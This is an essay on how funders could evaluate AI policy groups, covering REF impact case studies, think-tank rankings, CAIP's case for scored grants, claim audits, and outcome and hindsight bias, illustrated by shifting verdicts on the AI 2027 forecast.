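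Some evidence suggests that the rewards encouraged exaggeration. The Publication Plan's *Hype in research* (2023) describes a study by Ken Hyland and Kevin Jiang of 800 case studies from 2014. The case studies contained 2.11 promotional terms per 100 words, compared with 1.55 in research articles. In *Hype and the manufacture of impact in REF submissions*, Hyland and Jiang later examined 6,361 case studies from 2021 and again found promotional language throughout.

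Counting promotional words cannot show which claims were false, though. Case studies are written to argue that research mattered, so they naturally sound more promotional than journal articles, and there are none from before the rewards to compare them with. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer found more direct evidence in interviews published in 2017, in which British and Australian academics admitted to embellishing the impact they promised in grant applications. But promises about the future are easier to inflate than the past effects that the REF asks universities to document.

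The REF has also had benefits. Applied research gained standing in universities, and academics and managers broadly valued the attention to research's effects outside them. It also helped that assessors read the case studies instead of counting citations, because policy mentions did not correlate with the scores they gave.

In 2014 and 2021, every case study had to be based on research of at least two-star quality on a four-star scale. The 2029 rules drop this requirement. The change makes more locally rooted and collaborative work eligible, according to NCCPE's *Supporting your preparations REF 2029* (2025). That is a reasonable aim, but universities will also be able to earn credit for the influence of weak research. They still have a strong incentive to do good research, because its quality counts for 55% of the result. A funder who scored AI policy groups on influence alone would not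 give them that incentive.

### Ranking think tanks by reputation

For more than a decade, until his death in 2021, James McGann of the University of Pennsylvania published the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which ranked think tanks worldwide using nominations and votes from academics, journalists, officials and the think tanks themselves.

Critics, including Enrique Mendizabal, the founder of On Think Tanks, objected that the index measured how well known an institute was and compared organisations that did very different jobs. Voters could rate an institute without reading its work, and institutes could ask friends to nominate them. A high rank also made an institute better known, which would have helped it the following year. A funder who used the index to choose grantees would mostly have favoured large, old institutes in rich countries.

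### What AI policy groups report and funders ask for

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for stronger AI safety laws, stopped most of its operations in June 2025 for lack of funding. Its staff reported 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three congressional offices quoted CAIP in press releases about bills it had endorsed, and an office accepted its edits to a draft bill in three cases.

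These achievements represent different levels of uptake. The meetings show attention, the press releases are a kind of citation, and the edits show that legislators' offices adopted substantive suggestions. The edits are the best evidence of influence, since one of them expanded the powers of a proposed safety office. But a legislator's office can easily accept a suggestion for a bill that will never pass. One former CAIP staff member admitted not really knowing how much impact the organization had had.

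Research institutes report softer signs of influence. GovAI's annual report, for example, includes requests for advice and the jobs of former trainees. If Dafoe is right that most of the value lies in people, these signs may be better to report, but they are even harder to score.

AI safety funders mostly say that they want good reasoning and a good record. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* asks for a track record and a "theory of change", a concrete account of how the work could reduce risks from AI, though the fund will still support some projects with a vaguer case. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field, has published similar criteria, which it weighs "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, an investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add their own scores, and the fund supports applications with a high enough average.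 It does not publish a breakdown of the scores.

None of these funders pays per citation or per meeting, so inflating those counts would be of limited help to an applicant. But a funder's general impression of a group is also a proxy for the quality of its research, and the group can improve that impression by knowing the right people. The studies of British universities did not measure gaming in AI policy, so they cannot show how often groups in this field inflate counts or use connections in this way.

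### Green-Lowe's case for scored grants

Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, argued in 2025 that AI safety funders judge applications too informally and favour research over advocacy. He had previously worked on grant competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges scored applicants against published criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many flats as it had pledged. The letters turning down CAIP contained no scores. Open Philanthropy mentioned doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" in its letter but did not explain how it had judged them.

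Green-Lowe wants funders to publish their criteria and assign points to them. Staff could overrule the total score if they wrote down why. He estimates that this would cost funders about half a percent of the money they give away.

He bases his complaint about research on a count of staff from websites and LinkedIn. He found about 200 full-time researchers working on American AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He compares the field to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters, where better plans hardly matter because so few people are building. He suspects that funders prefer research partly because so many of their staff used to be researchers.

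The comparison assumes that the plans are sound. If they are flawed, more advocates will spread the mistakes faster, and Green-Lowe himself stresses that funders in AI governance get very little feedback about what works. Still, a field with hundreds of researchers and few people who can draft a bill will probably waste some good ideas.

One grantmaker warned Green-Lowe that groups scored on congressional meetings might arrange hundreds of useless ones. He replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and that hygiene inspections are useful even though restaurants know what is on the checklist. But dishes washed to pass an inspection are still clean, whereas a meeting held to earn a point may achieve nothing. Private conversations are also much harder to inspect than kitchens.

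He adds that cheating on a detailed scoring scheme would rarely be worth the trouble for a $1 million grant. That seems too optimistic, because CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, and a $1 million grant could have determined whether it survived.

Funders gave several reasons for their approach. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate reliably that grantmakers mostly had to use their best judgement. Another said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it set an especially high bar for groups with CAIP's legal status, which can lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Tax law, rather than a preference for research, may therefore explain some of the shortage of money for advocacy.

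The former staff member thought CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs. They also accepted that advocacy can do harm by making an issue partisan. But they agreed with Green-Lowe that funders had set the bar too high, and guessed that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy made a related argument in *lukeprog's quick takes*, though not in reply to Green-Lowe. He thinks most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years rather than from public campaigns. His examples, which he calls arguable, include company safety frameworks and chip export controls. Both are cases of uptake, but people still disagree about whether either counts as progress. Behind-the-scenes work can also be advocacy, as many of CAIP's meetings were, so his argument does not settle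 how much money should go to research.

Green-Lowe wrote after funders had rejected his own group, CAIP, but his argument for written criteria doesn't depend on whether CAIP deserved the money. Awarding points would let outsiders see a funder's reasons and argue with them, though it would not make the judgements much more accurate, because nobody knows which past grants succeeded.

### Audits, early review, corrections and delay

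A funder could discourage false claims of influence by checking a random sample of each group's claims. Suppose a group claims 40 instances of influence and has exaggerated 12 of them. If the funder picks five at random and asks for dated drafts or emails, it has an 85% chance of picking at least one exaggerated claim. If only four are exaggerated, the chance falls to 43%, so the penalty would have to be large enough to deter exaggeration even at those odds.

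Policy citations are worth checking even when nobody has cheated. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025) examined the 188 policy documents that Overton listed as citing 110 articles on maternal and newborn health. It kept only 115 after removing duplicates, errors and documents of the wrong kind. In 14 cases, the article appeared only in a list of evidence that the document's authors had decided not to use.

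An audit can confirm that a group influenced a law without showing that its advice was good. To assess the advice, reviewers could score a paper's reasoning when the paper is published, before anyone knows how far it will spread. Suppose their scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality. The top 5% by review would average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 0.6 for the top 5% by influence. The best combination of the two scores would raise the average only to about 1.1, assuming their errors are independent. If gaming had cut influence's correlation with quality to 0.1, adding influence to the review score would make almost no difference.

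A funder who still wants to reward influence could first require a minimum review score, as the REF used to do. Reviewers would have to work fast, which The Unjournal has found difficult. The funder would also need to choose the reviewers, because a research group that picks its own will pick friends.

An institute that finds a serious mistake in one of its influential reports weakens its own claim to success by disclosing it. A funder could promise not to lower the institute's score if it corrects the report and tells the officials who relied on it. A bonus for corrections would be riskier, because institutes could collect it by correcting trivial errors, while those that made no errors would get nothing.

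Funders could also wait longer before scoring. In the maternal health study, the median time from an article's publication to a policy citation was 183 weeks, or about three and a half years. This is probably an underestimate, because the newest articles had not been out long enough to receive late citations. A funder who scored the research after one year would have missed most of its uptake and favoured the articles that were cited soonest.

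AI policy moves faster than maternal health, and an early score can be wrong in either direction. Trump revoked the American compute threshold within 15 months of Biden introducing it, so a funder would have recorded a success after one year and a failure after two, without learning anything new about the research. Waiting four years would leave more time to find mistakes. But a small institute cannot pay its staff with a reward that arrives in four years, so the funder would have to pay for the work first, based on the early reviews, and hold back only a bonus for influence.

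## Outcome bias in judging adopted ideas

A funder who waits four years before scoring a report will often know how its advice turned out, and that knowledge can distort the score. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what people could have known when they made it. Hindsight bias is believing, once the outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was.

Suppose tests show that a new AI model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. A minister allows its release, and the accident happens. A reviewer with hindsight bias will say that the danger was obviously greater than 5%. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept the 5% figure and still think less of the decision than if nothing had gone wrong.

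### The original experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Some were told nothing about the result, and the others were told that one of the four outcomes had happened, though in most cases it had not. On average, students rated an outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely if they believed it had happened. For example, students who weren't told the result of the war gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

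Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the effect fell only to 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats than did those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Someone reviewing a failed policy may similarly decide that a minor caveat in the original report was an obvious warning.

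Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a heart operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown outcome bias in their ratings.

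The students might have suspected that the doctor had information that wasn't in the description. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, this time with gambles, in which everyone knew the exact odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In one experiment, 111 students could let a classmate choose between decks of cards for them. After reading that the classmate had won twice, 18 students became more willing to do so and one became less willing. After reading that the classmate had lost twice, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. A funder who keeps backing the author of one lucky report may also be mistaking luck for good judgment.

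### Later replications

Outcome bias has held up well when retested. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart operation case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of them thought they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 thought they should not, and even in that group ratings were higher after a success.

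Replications of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists a failed replication from 2024. That study also examined depressive symptoms and described its main result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two failures may come from the same data.

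People's memories of their own forecasts also show hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Months later, these people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that 84% of the participants showed the bias, and it discusses the study as a warning to anyone evaluating intelligence estimates.

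### When an outcome is fair evidence

The people who told Aiyer and colleagues that outcomes should count were right about some cases, but not the one they were judging. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the decision-maker knew things that the person judging it does not. After a patient dies, a family that never saw the surgeon's scans can reasonably suspect that they showed a danger. The outcome deserves more weight if the surgeon has a reason to hide what he knew, and less if the family can read the whole file.

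Outcomes can also teach people about the odds in similar cases. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws two of each colour, putting each ball back, and then draws another blue one. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of drawing blue should rise from 50% to 57%. But this does not mean someone who said 50% before the last draw made a mistake.

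An outcome should usually affect a reviewer's opinion of a published AI strategy report less than their opinion of a minister's private decision, because the reviewer can examine the evidence and reasoning in the report. The outcome still matters if the authors relied on something they could not publish, such as experience inside an AI company, or if the reviewer cannot judge the argument.

Suppose an institute recommends a rule that, on the best available evidence, has a 70% chance of working, and the rule fails. A reviewer who knows that 70% was the right figure should not change her opinion of the advice, because sound advice of this kind fails three times in ten.

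Normally she will be less sure. Suppose a good strategist's advice works 70% of the time, a poor one's works 50% of the time, and she is 80% confident that the author is good. Among 100 such authors with one tested idea each, the 80 good ones would produce 24 failures and the 20 poor ones would produce ten. After one failure, the chance that this author is good is 24 in 34, or 71%. After one success, it would be 85%. It would take three failures in a row to lower her confidence from 80% to below half, and few strategists have three major ideas adopted and tested in their lifetimes.

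One failure would be more informative if poor strategists did much worse. If their advice worked only 10% of the time, one failure would lower her confidence from 80% to 57%. But a gap that large is unlikely in a field where so much depends on events nobody controls.

### What is different about adopted ideas

Only adopted ideas can fail in public. If a government chooses one of two plans for testing AI models and it goes badly, that plan's author has a failure on record and the rejected plan's author does not, even if the rejected plan would have gone worse. In Baron and Hershey's study, students rated a man's choice of a safe $200 over a gamble higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when they learned that it would have won (9.3). With policies, nobody learns what the rejected option would have done, so critics can imagine that it would have worked.

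Outcomes are also weak evidence about an idea that people adopted only in diluted form, as some companies did with safety frameworks, or about a warning that people heeded. Suppose researchers warn of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals within five years. If they are right, the chance of an attack is 60% if nobody acts and 6% if the hospitals improve their defences. If they are wrong, it is 2% either way. A reviewer who was 50% confident in the warning should lower that to 29% after five quiet years in which nobody acted. If the hospitals did act, she should lower it only to 49%, because a quiet five years was likely whether or not the researchers were right.

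Anyone who predicts a harm that doesn't occur can claim to have prevented it. To check such a claim, the reviewer could look for attempted attacks that the new defences blocked, or for attacks on hospitals that had not improved their defences. The claim is more credible if the researchers said beforehand that they expected to see such evidence.

### Four verdicts on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop over the following few years. In the scenario, AI takes over the work of programmers at a leading company and advances to superintelligence during 2027. It has one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows down. US Vice President JD Vance read it, but attention is the weakest form of uptake, and nobody seems to have traced a decision by his administration to the scenario.

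The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the main events, but thought it more likely than not that they would come later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, explained at the time that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median (the date by which he thought the events were as likely as not to have happened) to 2028. His colleagues' medians were later still.

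In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected the best score on a test of software engineering to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was now 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in this and similar articles. Part of the confusion came from comparing the original most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change.

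The forecast timelines then became shorter again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo later added that progress looked more like 75% of the predicted pace, and in August the group shortened its timelines slightly further.

The largest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

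The table shows how a reviewer who relied on outcomes might have graded the scenario at each date.

| Date | What the reviewer could see | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Almost nothing to check yet | Bold, but too early to grade |
| February 2026 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and longer forecasts from the authors | Alarmist |
| August 2026 | Progress at about 75%, and somewhat shorter forecasts | Too fast, but not absurd |
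| November 2026 | AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario | Prophetic |

The reviewer would have been grading the same text each time, apart from a note clarifying the dates. The November verdict is also premature, because the most important year has not begun and METR thought the true speed could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

The verdict also depends on which predictions the reviewer emphasises. An article at Second Thoughts, a site about AI, objected that by the authors' own estimate AI was providing only 17% of the predicted boost to research, and that the 65% average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data centres. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's projections. The scenario had looked weakest on the boost to research, but by November a closely related measure had become the main evidence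 in its favour.

### The forecast, the reasoning and the policy message

A fair review would grade the reasoning in *AI 2027* separately from the accuracy of its forecast. Some of its faults were visible from the start and would be faults however quickly AI advanced. One critic found mistakes in the model behind the dates, and the authors paid a $500 bounty and agreed to fix most of them, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They had also published a graph with an error. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

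The November evidence supported the scenario but counted against the newer model its authors were using by then. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred. They treated this as a sign that something was wrong with the model and began looking for the cause. The evidence also doesn't show that they were wrong to lengthen their forecasts the previous winter. Progress had been slower than in the scenario, and ignoring that would have been poor reasoning even if it had left them closer to the eventual answer.

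The policy message of *AI 2027* is harder to identify. The authors wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but some readers took it as advocacy because, in the more hopeful ending, the White House centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it did present as a recommendation. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

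Accurate dates would make such a plan more urgent, but it might still fail if China refused to cooperate or companies evaded the limits, even if every forecast in *AI 2027* came true. And if superintelligence took until 2035, an agreement to prepare for it might still be a good idea. An official who asks only whether *AI 2027* was right could easily accept or reject the plan because of a forecast that does not settle whether the plan is good.

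### Safeguards for reviewers

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to help much, since Fischhoff's students mostly failed to do it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his review of later work, finds that warnings about the bias have little effect but changing how people think through the problem may help. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before people evaluated them reduced outcome bias. Before looking up what happened, a reviewer of a policy report could similarly summarize what its authors knew and why they gave their advice.

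An early review of the kind suggested for funders avoids outcome bias if someone keeps the dated grade. The Unjournal's evaluations already provide such records. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, but they published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions and how each turned out, so outsiders can check the grading. Critics can also record their predictions in advance. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that by the end of that year AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself or have fully automated AI research.

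Such records should include a forecast's conditions. If companies and governments slow AI development substantially and people are still doing most AI research at the end of 2027, the critic's prediction will have come true, but the November forecast will not have failed, because it was conditional on there being no such slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is probably too short to count, but the authors could say now how long a delay would need to be.

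Hiding outcomes from graders would deal with the bias most directly, but nobody seems to have tried it on policy research. Aiyer and colleagues point out that even their experiment on outcome bias, and the one they repeated, lacked a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so neither study can show how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it. Hiding the outcome would be impossible for *AI 2027*, since any qualified grader follows the news about AI. It could work for an obscure proposal from a few years ago, if an editor removed the names and dates and chose graders who had not followed that policy.

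Reviewers could also grade adopted proposals together with rejected ones that addressed the same problem in the same year. They would have to compare the reasoning, because the rejected proposals have no outcomes. This too seems untried in AI strategy, but people have similarly scored forecasts whether or not anyone acted on them. In one survey, forecasters expected the best score on the same software engineering test to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%, so *AI 2027* was not the only forecast that was too high on that test. The same forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups over 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most.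 A reviewer who graded only *AI 2027* in February 2026 would have found it too fast and missed the many less famous forecasts that were too slow.
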